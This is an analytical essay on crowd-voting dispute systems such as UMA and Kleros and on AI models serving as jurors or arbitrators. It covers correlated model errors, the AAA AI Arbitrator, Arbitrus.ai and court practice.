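UMA uses an "optimistic oracle". An oracle supplies a blockchain with outside facts, and an optimistic one accepts an answer unless someone objects. A proposer posts an answer and a bond. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), others then have between two hours and two days to challenge it. On Polymarket, a first challenge can reset the question and prompt a new proposal. If a dispute goes further, UMA's token holders vote in secret over two to four days, and those who vote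 against the result lose part of their stake.

Hardly any questions get that far. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1%. Many challenges are also routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of those it examined concerned answers proposed too early.

The disputes that do reach a vote can be worth a lot of money to the voters. Liu and colleagues describe how someone with enough votes can profit once an outcome is clear. They can buy shares in the losing side for a few cents, get the wrong answer through and redeem the shares for a dollar each. Kleros uses tokens to draw jurors at random, who then have one vote per seat, whereas UMA's token holders vote directly with their tokens, without a draw. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction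 markets, reports that five digital wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result.

In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Ukraine did not agree, but UMA's voters ruled "Yes". *Accord* (2026), a design for a rival crowd court, attributes the result to a single actor with about 25% of UMA's voting power. No higher body could correct it. UMA relies on the expectation that a corrupt oracle would ruin the value of its token. Liu and colleagues object that this penalty is unrelated to what a cheat can gain from a particular market and doesn't compensate the victims. They would require enough stake behind each vote to make cheating unprofitable, and a trusted reviewer above the voters could take that stake to compensate users.

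The most famous UMA vote decided a Polymarket bet on whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. On 24 June, he appeared at a NATO summit in a black outfit. Bankless reports that the BBC, PBS and *The New York Times* all called it a suit. Others thought the cut was unconventional. Someone proposed "Yes", and a series of disputes followed. In the last one, 93.25% of the voting power backed "No" and 5.44% backed "Yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market closed as a "No" on 8 July with $242 million in total trading.

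Many losing bettors alleged manipulation. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion, and that token holders had every reason to follow the rules because a rigged system would make their tokens worthless. The lopsided vote does not show which account is right, because a voter who was sure that it was a suit, but expected "No" to win, would have lost money by voting "Yes". Voters also had an innocent reason to expect "No". Bankless notes that an identical market in May had ended that way, although Zelensky had worn a similar outfit then too. That precedent gave voters an answer to converge on, whether or not it was correct. Voters could also talk to one another, unlike the strangers in Schelling's New York example. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes anonymous traders debating such outcomes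 in an online chatroom.

### How much crowd courts decide

In its paper, Kleros promised a court for every kind of dispute, but its caseload is more modest. In its review of 2025, Kleros counts nearly 120 cases to date for Lemon, an Argentine financial technology company, and nearly 15 for the consumer protection office in the city of Junín. Three official cases came from Lavalle, a department of Mendoza Province, in a pilot that the provincial supreme court supported. Kleros describes this pilot as a "jury opinion" layer for small consumer and neighbourhood disputes, which suggests a smaller role than a judge's.

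The busiest work on this list is curation. Kleros maintains public lists, for example of labels for blockchain addresses, and its Curation Court decides whether a contested entry belongs on one. That court had handled 508 disputes by the end of 2025, 235 of them that year. Kleros has also opened a curation court for AI jurors. Curation questions suit a crowd because they come with written criteria, similar cases recur, and jurors can often check the answer themselves. A record built largely on such questions gives little reason to trust a crowd with a contested contract, where the evidence is messy and the parties may be lying.

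### Is a crowd's ruling an award?

If the money is already in escrow, the winner may not care whether the ruling legally counts as an arbitral award, because the contract pays anyway. That status matters when the money is elsewhere, because the winner of an arbitral award can enforce it in more than 170 jurisdictions under the New York Convention of 1958. It also matters to the loser, who can ask a court to annul an award.

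Kleros has claimed that its process fits "a legally binding arbitration protocol", in a statement quoted in *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel, 2026). Its designers were more cautious in a footnote to their 2021 paper, where they said that they use the word "arbitration" informally and that the legal status of the decisions is "a subject of research".

Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel, two legal scholars at Oxford, argue that a ruling from Kleros or UMA is not an arbitral award, even when it is correct. In their view, an arbitrator has to look for the answer that the facts and the law best justify, but Kleros and UMA pay people to predict what a majority will choose. A juror who predicts well may reach the correct answer without judging the case.

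They also doubt that the predictions will be right very often. They say the parties would have settled if the answer were obvious, so the cases that reach a crowd tend to lack a focal point. Worse, a case may have a "phony" focal point. If jurors believe that most of their colleagues share some prejudice, each has an incentive to vote in line with it, and the outcome can be stable even though it is wrong.

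The claim about settlement is probably too strong for small disputes, where people often refuse to pay simply because they can get away with it. The many default rulings in British Columbia also suggest this. A crowd may handle such cases well enough. The point about phony focal points is harder to answer, because in the suit market UMA's payments did not distinguish between a voter who studied the photographs and one who looked up the result of the May market.

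Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel add that a tribunal deliberates and gives reasons, while a crowd court counts votes. Sharma partly answers this by noting that jurors may publish their analyses even though Kleros hides their votes, and that some have argued about cases in group chats. He also points out that ordinary arbitrators have financial incentives too, including to please whoever appointed them. But a published analysis is one juror's opinion, not the panel's reasoning, and Lesaege and colleagues concede that software cannot easily tell a real justification from a random string of characters. A judge reviewing such a ruling might have little to examine beyond the vote count.

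In August 2025, Argentina's consumer protection authority issued Resolution 893/2025. According to Kleros, the resolution lets private people and organizations act as consumer ombudsmen if they meet certain requirements and are accepted by the government. These ombudsmen can handle complaints against companies that have chosen to use their services, and their rulings become legally binding if the consumer accepts them.

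Kleros says that this gives the ruling legal force comparable to that of a court decision. That overstates the effect of the crowd's vote, because the binding force comes from the government's approval, the company's decision to join and, above all, the consumer's acceptance of a ruling she has already seen. Whether the jurors were judging or guessing matters much less when a consumer who thinks the ruling absurd can reject it.

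The company has no such right to refuse a ruling, but it chooses which ombudsman to use, and it brings repeat business that an ombudsman would not want to lose. The right to refuse protects a consumer from a ruling she can see is bad, but it protects her less when she is offered half of what she is owed and cannot tell.

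## What changes when AI models replace the crowd's jurors?

An AI model reads a case file faster than a human juror and costs far less than the juror's fee, so a crowd court with AI jurors could take more disputes and afford larger panels. But a larger panel helps only if its members don't all make the same mistakes.

### The same 99 disputes, three models

In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe a direct test using cases from Lemon, the Argentine company that sends some customer complaints to Kleros. They had two models decide 99 disputes over unauthorized withdrawals, failed transfers and contested charges, ruling for either the customer or Lemon in each. Both models received the same decision rules as the human jurors.

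ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Ast and colleagues write that Claude came closer to the human jurors. They don't say how many cases the jurors decided for the customer, but a total closer to 14 than to 3 would be at least 9.

Given the same cases, the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, made the same ruling in 88 of them. Of the 11 rulings that changed, ten went from the customer to Lemon and one went the other way. The agreement rate was 89%, mostly because both versions sided with Lemon in 84 cases. But of the 14 customers who won under the older version, only four would have won under the newer one.

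In one of the changed cases, a customer disputed a card payment of about $60 to an online processor. The card had been dormant since 2022, and the customer pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking them to the charge. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. It reasoned that a charge from a legitimate processor was more consistent with a data breach at another company than with a proven failure by Lemon.

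Both versions had the same evidence and rules but differed on who had to prove what. That difference can decide a dispute like this one, because a customer can hardly prove that she did not make a payment, while the company holds the authentication records.

Ast and colleagues describe the newer version's approach as stricter and more consistent, though that doesn't make it more correct. Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour, whereas under consumer law in many countries, judges must read them against the company that wrote them.

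The article doesn't report running the same version twice, so some of the 11 changes may be due to chance. But chance alone should move rulings in both directions about equally often, and would produce a split at least as lopsided as ten to one only about 1% of the time.

The three authors are not neutral. Ast founded Kleros and runs it, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to average out individual leanings, and Kleros's business is running panels. Averaging works only if the models lean in different directions, and the authors' own numbers allow a rough test of that. If the three models had voted as a panel, customers would have won the four cases in which both versions of Claude sided with them, plus at most the three in which ChatGPT did. That makes between four and seven wins, fewer than the human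 jurors awarded.

### Matching UMA's voters

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models on a larger set of cases, 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had reached a final result. The models searched the web and were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and its majority answer counted.

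| Model | Matched UMA's result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The first column shows agreement with UMA, which Wen and colleagues treat as the truth. If the set included the market on Ukraine's mineral deal, a model that correctly answered "No" would have been marked wrong. Suppose UMA got 13 of the 259 questions (5%) wrong and each question had two possible answers. DeepSeek's real accuracy could then be as low as 84.6%, if it made the same 13 mistakes, or as high as 94.6%, if it avoided them all.

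A model could also match the voters without judging the question. Before a vote ends, market prices and online arguments often show which way it is likely to go. Wen and colleagues don't report how well a simple rule, such as always answering "No", would have scored. Their result suggests that a good model could have replaced UMA's voters without changing most payouts, but it doesn't show whether the right people got paid. The 27 markets on which DeepSeek and UMA differed would be a good place to start checking.

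The second column doesn't measure accuracy either, because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. The search version of GPT-4o was far more likely than the ordinary version to give the same answer three times, but it matched UMA less often.

### Courts built for AI jurors

In 2025 Kleros launched the Automated Curation Court, with rules and fees adapted to AI jurors. It put test cases through the court to see how different AI tools answered and how they responded to the court's incentives. It also had language models review past and current cases to compare their decisions with those of human jurors. Kleros's annual review describes these experiments but gives no results.

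GenLayer is a blockchain designed for AI judgment from the start. Its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, each run a language model. Suppose the escrow for the $1,000 illustrations ran on it. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The contract asks whether the drawings meet the agreement.
2. The network picks a small group of validators at random, one of them as leader. One of the project's founders told DL News that each case gets five.
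3. The leader's model proposes an answer.
4. The other validators vote on whether that answer is equivalent to an acceptable one. Two answers can differ in wording and still count as equivalent.
5. A party who objects can appeal, and more validators can then take part.

An average transaction takes about 100 seconds and becomes final after 30 minutes if nobody appeals, according to *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*.

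In the sample contract in GenLayer's documentation, a wizard guards a gold coin. An adventurer asks for the coin, and the model run by one validator, the leader, answers yes or no. Every other validator puts the same request to its own model and accepts the leader's answer only if its model gives the same one. The contract's developer writes this check and could write a weaker one, such as checking only that the leader's answer is a yes or a no. Five validators could then approve a verdict that only one model had reached.

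GenLayer expects validators to run different models, with some using GPT and others Llama or Claude. But the check in the sample contract compares only the answers, so it can't show which models produced them or whether five votes all came from the same one.

Other projects are at an early stage. Internet Court, a service for disputes between AI agents, sends evidence to a jury on GenLayer, which can find for either party or return "undetermined". The instructions that agents need to use the service had four installs in March, according to their listing on Heurist (2026), and Internet Court's contracts ran on a test network. In October Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, outlined a plan for AI jurors or arbitrators, combined with human arbitrators, to settle disputes over AI agents' work. He did not describe it as live, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle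 AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026).

### What a panel is worth when its members err together

GenLayer's case for accuracy relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. According to the company's pitch deck, quoted in *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct result if each participant is more likely than not to be right. The theorem also requires the voters to err independently, as Kohli (2026) points out in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, but the quoted passage omits this condition.

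A majority vote is much more reliable when the jurors' mistakes are independent. If 25 jurors are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in about one case in 2,700. Now suppose that in half of all cases something in the file leads them all to the same answer, which is wrong 20% of the time, and that in the other half they judge independently. Each juror is as accurate as before, but the majority is now wrong in about one case in ten.

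Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one juror's mistake reveals nothing about another's and 1 if they always err together. (In the example it is 0.5.) To see what it does to a panel, score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of a single score. The average score of n jurors then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

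For m independent jurors the variance is simply σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent jurors the panel is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 25 jurors and r = 0.5, that is 25 ÷ 13, or about 1.9.

| Jurors on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Upper limit | none | 5 | 2.6 | 2 |

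The upper limit is 1 ÷ r, however many jurors there are. The formula describes how much the vote share varies from case to case, so it is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. In the example, the 25 jurors do about as well as three independent ones, a little better than the formula's estimate of 1.9.

### How alike current models are

Kohli measured r, the correlation between models' errors, for nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all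 nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task. The comparison is biased toward the humans, because their own majority defined the right answer, so a prejudice that most of them shared would not have counted as an error. Still, it suggests that replacing people with models could make a court's votes much less independent of one another.

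Newer models gave similar figures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, and found average correlations of 0.46 on a general mix of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. On the general mix, the correlation was only slightly lower between models from different companies (0.46) than between models from the same company (0.53). In a larger pool of 67 models, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted. If all the available models get a dispute wrong in this way, appealing to a larger AI panel will not correct the ruling.

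AI models tend to make the same mistakes in law as well as in mathematics. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others too often outvoted it. A court can't simply use the best model, because identifying it requires known correct answers, which real disputes seldom have.

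Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that they make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. They also found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. GenLayer promises that its election of validators will admit only the most capable, so it may end up with jurors that fail on the same cases.

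Lower correlation may not help much anyway. If two models are wrong about a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time and r is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing the second model with a less similar one, so that r falls to 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the replacement is wrong 25% of the time, the figure is 9.5%, and most of the benefit has gone.

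Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice when they read models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used a second method to read the models, that share rose slightly.

People should be less impressed than they are when AI jurors agree. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes an October 2025 mock robbery trial, based on a real juvenile case, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as jurors. The models deliberated and unanimously acquitted a teenager whom the real judge had found guilty. The judge may well have been wrong, but the models' agreement is much weaker evidence of that than the agreement of three people who reached the same view separately, because the models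 share many errors and had discussed the case.

A panel of models can still be better than a human crowd. Even a single model that is wrong 5% of the time beats the majority vote of three independent human jurors who are each wrong 20% of the time, since that vote is wrong in about 10% of cases. But the model's mistakes may be more systematic. A careless juror errs more or less at random, while a model that puts the burden of proof on the wrong party will repeatedly rule wrongly against customers with the same kind of complaint.

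### Focal points among copies of one model

Schelling's strangers had to imagine what someone else would think of. A copy of a language model can predict other copies' answers much more easily by answering the question itself, because copies with the same file and instructions will usually give the same answer. In the Polymarket test, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the questions. Copies will therefore tend to agree whether the answer is true or false, so their agreement shows little beyond what that model tends to answer.

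Several of Kleros's protections depend on jurors deciding independently. Secret voting keeps jurors from copying one another, but AI jurors built on the same model can agree without seeing each other's votes. The random draw spreads seats among different token holders, but they may all run the same model.

Copies of the same model might resist one attack better than people do. The dishonest buyer offers each juror $31 to vote for the buyer, payable only if the freelancer wins anyway, which tempts a juror who expects the others to vote for the freelancer. Three copies that all voted alike would each earn $10 whichever side they chose, because the bribe pays nothing if the buyer wins. The offer would therefore give them no reason to switch, provided they took their similarity into account. A model that treated the other votes as fixed would still have a reason to accept.

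The payments also give jurors a reason to use the same model. Suppose 80% of the other jurors run model A, the rest run model B, and the two models disagree about a case. On the earlier three-seat panel, with a $10 fee per juror, a $20 deposit at risk and no appeals, a juror can expect to gain $13.60 by voting with A or lose $4.40 by voting with B. These figures are the same whether A or B is right, so the owner of a more accurate but less common model would earn more by switching to A or by telling the model to predict A's answer.

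The reward for a lone dissenter who wins on appeal could offset this, but only if the appeal panel sides with B. If most of that panel also ran A, the appeal would probably end in the same ruling.

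## How far have arbitration bodies and state courts let AI decide?

Arbitration bodies and state courts have moved more slowly than GenLayer and Kleros, which could use AI jurors without asking anyone's permission. Courts and arbitration bodies work under laws written with human deciders in mind, and a scandal over one ruling would damage confidence in the others. Where they have let a model write a decision, they have usually had a person sign it.

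### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit, supplies the rules, staff and arbitrators for private disputes. In November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator to construction disputes with two parties and no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls this the first time a major arbitral institution has used an AI tool to generate awards.

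Suppose a building owner withholds the last $40,000 from a contractor because the new roof leaks, and the contractor blames the owner's design. The case would go through these steps, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a web page about the tool, and the law firm Dechert:

1. The owner and the contractor both agree to use the AI Arbitrator. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
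2. Each side uploads a statement of its position, its evidence and the law it relies on.
3. The model summarizes the claims, the exhibits and the law, and the parties correct its mistakes. It then writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both parties can comment.
4. A human arbitrator trained to use the tool reads the summaries and the comments, edits the model's account of the key issues and has it analyze each one.
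5. The model drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed, signs it and issues it.

The third step improves on much ordinary practice because the contractor can correct a misreading of its argument before anyone rules on it. A party who loses before a human arbitrator may not learn that the arbitrator misunderstood its argument until it reads the award, when it is too late to correct the mistake.

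However, the parties don't see the model's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A contractor can correct a statement that the roof was finished in March, for example, but not the model's inference that the contractor must therefore have known about the leak. Nor can either side compare the draft with the final award to see how much the arbitrator changed. Arbitrators in ordinary cases also keep their drafts private, but there the parties don't need the draft to know who did the reasoning.

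The American Arbitration Association insists that a human arbitrator, not its AI tool, always decides the case. That is true of the formal process. But the association also describes the tool as mainly for analysis and summary, which understates its role, since it recommends who should win and writes out the reasons.

### What the model learned from

The AI Arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an extract from a feature in The Verge. The association then trained it on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled. Mayer Brown puts the number of awards at more than 1,500, while Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) gives about 1,400 cases, all decided on documents alone.

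The fact that the cases were decided on documents alone matters more than the difference in the count, because the model can learn from nearly everything the arbitrator had. In a case with witnesses, the award may depend on how a foreman answered a question, which the written file may not capture. Troutman Pepper Locke describes this collection of cases as relatively unusual and expects the lack of similar ones to make expansion harder.

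A model can also learn from past awards only how the association's arbitrators have ruled. If they were too generous to owners in disputes over leaking roofs, a model that imitates them well will make the same mistake.

### The savings and the missing awards

The American Arbitration Association has promoted the AI Arbitrator with its own estimates that cases take 20 to 25% less time and cost at least 35% less. In October 2025, before the launch, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed these numbers to "early testing". The association's later web page attributes them to early results from the AI Arbitrator, but elsewhere on the page gives the cost saving as 35 to 45%.

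Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association also told Bloomberg the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40 to 50%. A reduction of 25% would leave 45 to 56 days. The two estimates can't both describe the typical case, though they may cover different kinds of case.

Neither estimate was based on finished cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI Arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Spoken Goods' *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, a summary of a podcast interview with Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, mentions one case on the docket.

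Quinn Emanuel also reported that the American Arbitration Association expected to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute later in 2026. In June 2026, the association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* still described more dispute types as a future possibility and mentioned no completed case.

### A simulated ruling for one side

In March 2026 the association launched a second product, the Resolution Simulator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). It uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, but one party can use it alone, before filing a case. A contractor uploads its own documents and receives a non-binding simulated decision.

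The announcement covers only construction disputes. LawNext's *Articles Posted in March, 2026* (2026) describes the Simulator as covering commercial disputes too, while Dechert expected a version for both kinds to come out in June. On either account, the association was more willing to extend the simulation beyond construction than to extend the binding process.

The association hopes that lawyers who try the Simulator will become more willing to use the AI Arbitrator, according to Quinn Emanuel. But it could also make them less willing. If the Simulator predicts the AI Arbitrator's rulings well and both sides try it on the leaking roof dispute, the side that expects to lose has a good reason to refuse the AI Arbitrator and ask for a human. A clause signed before the dispute would remove that choice, but a party that already knows its forecast has little reason to sign one.

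The losing side may also decide to settle, which is one of the uses the association intends. If the contractor accepts $15,000 because a simulation went badly, the model has in practice settled the dispute without an arbitrator looking at its work. The contractor can ignore the simulation, but a small firm without a lawyer may find that hard. The simulation is also based on one side's papers, so it may be wrong because the other side's best document was missing.

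### Arbitrus.ai

Fortuna Arbitration, an American start-up founded by a Harvard law student, a computer scientist and a practising lawyer, went further with a service called Arbitrus.ai. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) gave the launch date as 3 February 2025.

Under the company's rules (Fortuna Arbitration, 2025), the software decides the case. The other side has seven days to answer a claim. A reply, an exchange of documents and a written hearing can each take another seven days, and the ruling is due within three days after that. Without extensions, the parties have a ruling within 31 days and an award within another 30.

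Arbitrus.ai's rules require a "human agent" of the company to sign awards on the software's behalf, but they don't generally require that person to read the case. The company may review the software's work, but must do so only for certain rulings, such as dismissals. LawNext reported that people would review the output at least during the first phase. After that, the signature could become a formality, which would make Arbitrus.ai an AI enforcer in practice.

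The software also doesn't have to give reasons unless the parties ask for them in writing beforehand or the arbitrator thinks them appropriate. The loser can appeal to a committee of the company by showing that the software broke the rules, or that it invented a case or a fact (a "hallucination") and the invention was serious enough to matter. This right of appeal is much weaker without reasons, because a contractor who receives a one-line award can't tell whether the software invented anything.

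Even with full reasons, the hallucination ground is narrow. The contractor could use it to appeal if the software made up an inspection report on the roof, but not if the software overlooked the page that cleared the contractor in a genuine report, because the rules exclude complaints that the software misrepresented a fact or gave it too little attention. When both sides have filed their evidence, the software seems much more likely to misread a document than to invent one.

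Fortuna also sells forecasts of how Arbitrus.ai would rule. Either party can buy one before a case begins, and neither has to tell the other. Under the rules, everyone must presume that both sides have bought one. But a company with hundreds of similar contracts is much more likely to buy forecasts than a customer with one complaint, and it can use them to choose which disputes to file.

In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, the founders of Arbitrus.ai and a co-author promise to cut the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000 (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025). In a footnote, they calculate that an efficient human arbitrator who charges $500 an hour and spends 21 hours on a claim below $75,000 would cost $10,500, which they consider well below average. Arbitrus.ai charges $5,000 for a commercial claim of that size, so it saves about half, not the promised nine tenths.

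The evidence published with the service's launch consisted of rulings on 100 hypothetical disputes. Gandall and colleagues found no invented sources or incomplete answers in the rulings, but two sources did not support the point they were cited for. These checks can catch a badly written ruling, but a ruling can pass them all and still favour the wrong side. LawNext reports that the company had introduced the software to institutions in Latin America, including the Lima bar association, but mentions no real dispute that the software had settled.

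### State courts

A state court doesn't need both sides to opt in, so it could start using an AI decider much faster than an arbitration body could. Companies have noticed this, and the legal AI company Clio hired McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, to run its business with the judiciary. She was due to leave the American Arbitration Association in October 2026, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

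Estonia's "robot judge", the most famous example of an AI judge, never existed. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing an AI to decide small claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. The story spread widely and still appears in articles about the future of courts. In February 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice called it misleading and said that the public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition to start one. The ministry was interested in the much more modest aim of automating steps in court procedure.

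China has gone further in practice. It opened a court for internet disputes in Hangzhou in 2017 and two more, in Beijing and Guangzhou, the following year. The courts take filings, evidence and testimony online. Reporters who visited Hangzhou in 2019 saw an animated judge on a screen question the parties while human judges watched and made the important rulings. The visit produced headlines about AI judges.

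In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court set a national rule that AI may assist with tasks such as drafting documents but may not decide cases in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Its output is only for reference. Judges remain responsible for their decisions, but the rule can't guarantee that a judge with a heavy caseload will rewrite an AI draft that looks acceptable.

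Judges in England have had official guidance on AI since December 2023. It makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and advises against using AI for legal analysis. In a 2025 tax case, the tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used an AI tool to summarize documents when ruling on a procedural application without a hearing. He said he had evaluated the arguments entirely himself. The disclosure is useful because it lets the parties know which part of the work the software did.

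Some American judges have been less careful. Bloomberg Government notes that several have faced criticism over AI-related errors in their rulings. The danger is undisclosed use, since a court that has never announced an AI pilot may still issue decisions that a model largely wrote.

| System | Degree of automation | Record |
|---|---|---|
| English tax tribunal, 2025 | AI assists, person decides | One disclosed procedural ruling |
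| Chinese courts | AI assists or drafts, judge signs | Real cases, in judges' names |
| AI Arbitrator | AI drafts, human signs | No award by March 2026 |
| Arbitrus.ai | AI decides, humans hear narrow appeals | 100 hypothetical cases at launch |
| Estonia's reported "robot judge" | AI decides, human hears appeals | None, and the ministry denied the project |

### The people who now get no hearing

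Many disputes never reach an enforcer, so an AI enforcer would not always replace a human one. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion essay from May 2026, makes this argument about courts. It says that small, simple cases clog dockets and each has to wait for a human judge. More people could have their disputes heard, it argues, if the parties could choose an AI judge and get a decision immediately.

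Cost also keeps people out. If a human decision costs $10,500, as in Gandall and colleagues' example, a contractor who is owed $8,000 and has to pay that fee loses money even if she wins, so she won't bring the claim. A 35% saving lowers the fee to $6,825, which makes her claim just worth bringing, but a $3,000 claim still isn't. Arbitrus.ai's lowest consumer price, $225 to file and $225 to close, would make that claim worth bringing too. The argument that AI widens access is therefore much stronger for a system that nearly eliminates the human's time than for one that trims it, but such a system also leaves the human little time to review the decision.

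There is demand for AI arbitrators. Smaller companies and people without lawyers account for nearly 40% of the American Arbitration Association's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*. In Legal Tech Monitor's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2025), an insurance company's chief lawyer said she would send any case under $50,000 to an AI arbitrator "in a heartbeat".

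McCormack's argument is also about quality. According to Briefly, she envisions an AI decider that would make mistakes, as judges do, but would not be overworked. It could check that both sides agreed it had understood the facts, and it could rule on every issue they raised. An exhausted judge with ten minutes for each case often does neither. The objection that a model falls short of an excellent judge with plenty of time is weak for people who can realistically expect only ten minutes of a judge's time, or none.

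But this argument doesn't cover a party who prefers delay. An owner who is wrongly withholding $40,000 is happy with a slow and expensive process. If the AI Arbitrator needs his agreement after the dispute has begun, he will refuse, much as traders ignored complaints on the European Union's platform. An opt-in service works best when both parties want a quick answer, and such parties were already the most likely to settle.

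The parties can consent beforehand, in the contract, which may be fair enough between two construction firms. But in a phone contract or a job offer, the company writes the clause, and the customer or employee must take it or leave it. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects its tool to reach consumer and employment disputes eventually, and that lawyers for workers already regard employment arbitration as tilted toward employers. These are the disputes in which the most people lack an affordable hearing, but also those in which consent is least meaningful.

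A court could avoid the problem by requiring the defendant to take part, as British Columbia's tribunal does. But lower costs attract more claims of every kind, including weak ones and bulk claims from debt collectors. If a person must decide each claim, waits can grow, as they have in British Columbia. Removing that person would shorten the waits, but the parties would lose the protection of a human decision, which the tribunal has kept.

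### Why parties have held back

So far, AI arbitration has lacked willing parties rather than disputes to decide. Klemchuk's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, written by a sceptical lawyer, predicts that two businesses will rarely both want to "roll the dice" on a binding AI ruling. The AI Arbitrator's first months support that prediction, though new arbitration procedures often start slowly. A clause written into a contract in November 2025 produces a case only if that contract leads to a dispute.

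The savings may also be too small to overcome the doubts. A single arbitrator typically handles these small construction disputes for a fixed fee, according to *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* (Brauer, 2026). The association started with the cases best suited to a model, which were already among the cheapest to decide.

Another concern is that courts won't uphold an award. A winner who saves a few thousand dollars on arbitration can easily spend it on a court fight over whether the arbitrator really decided the case. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement under American federal law is questionable if no human signs off on the award. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court has already set aside an award for overreliance on AI. The human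 signature on the AI Arbitrator's awards protects the winner against this kind of challenge, whether or not it makes the ruling more accurate.

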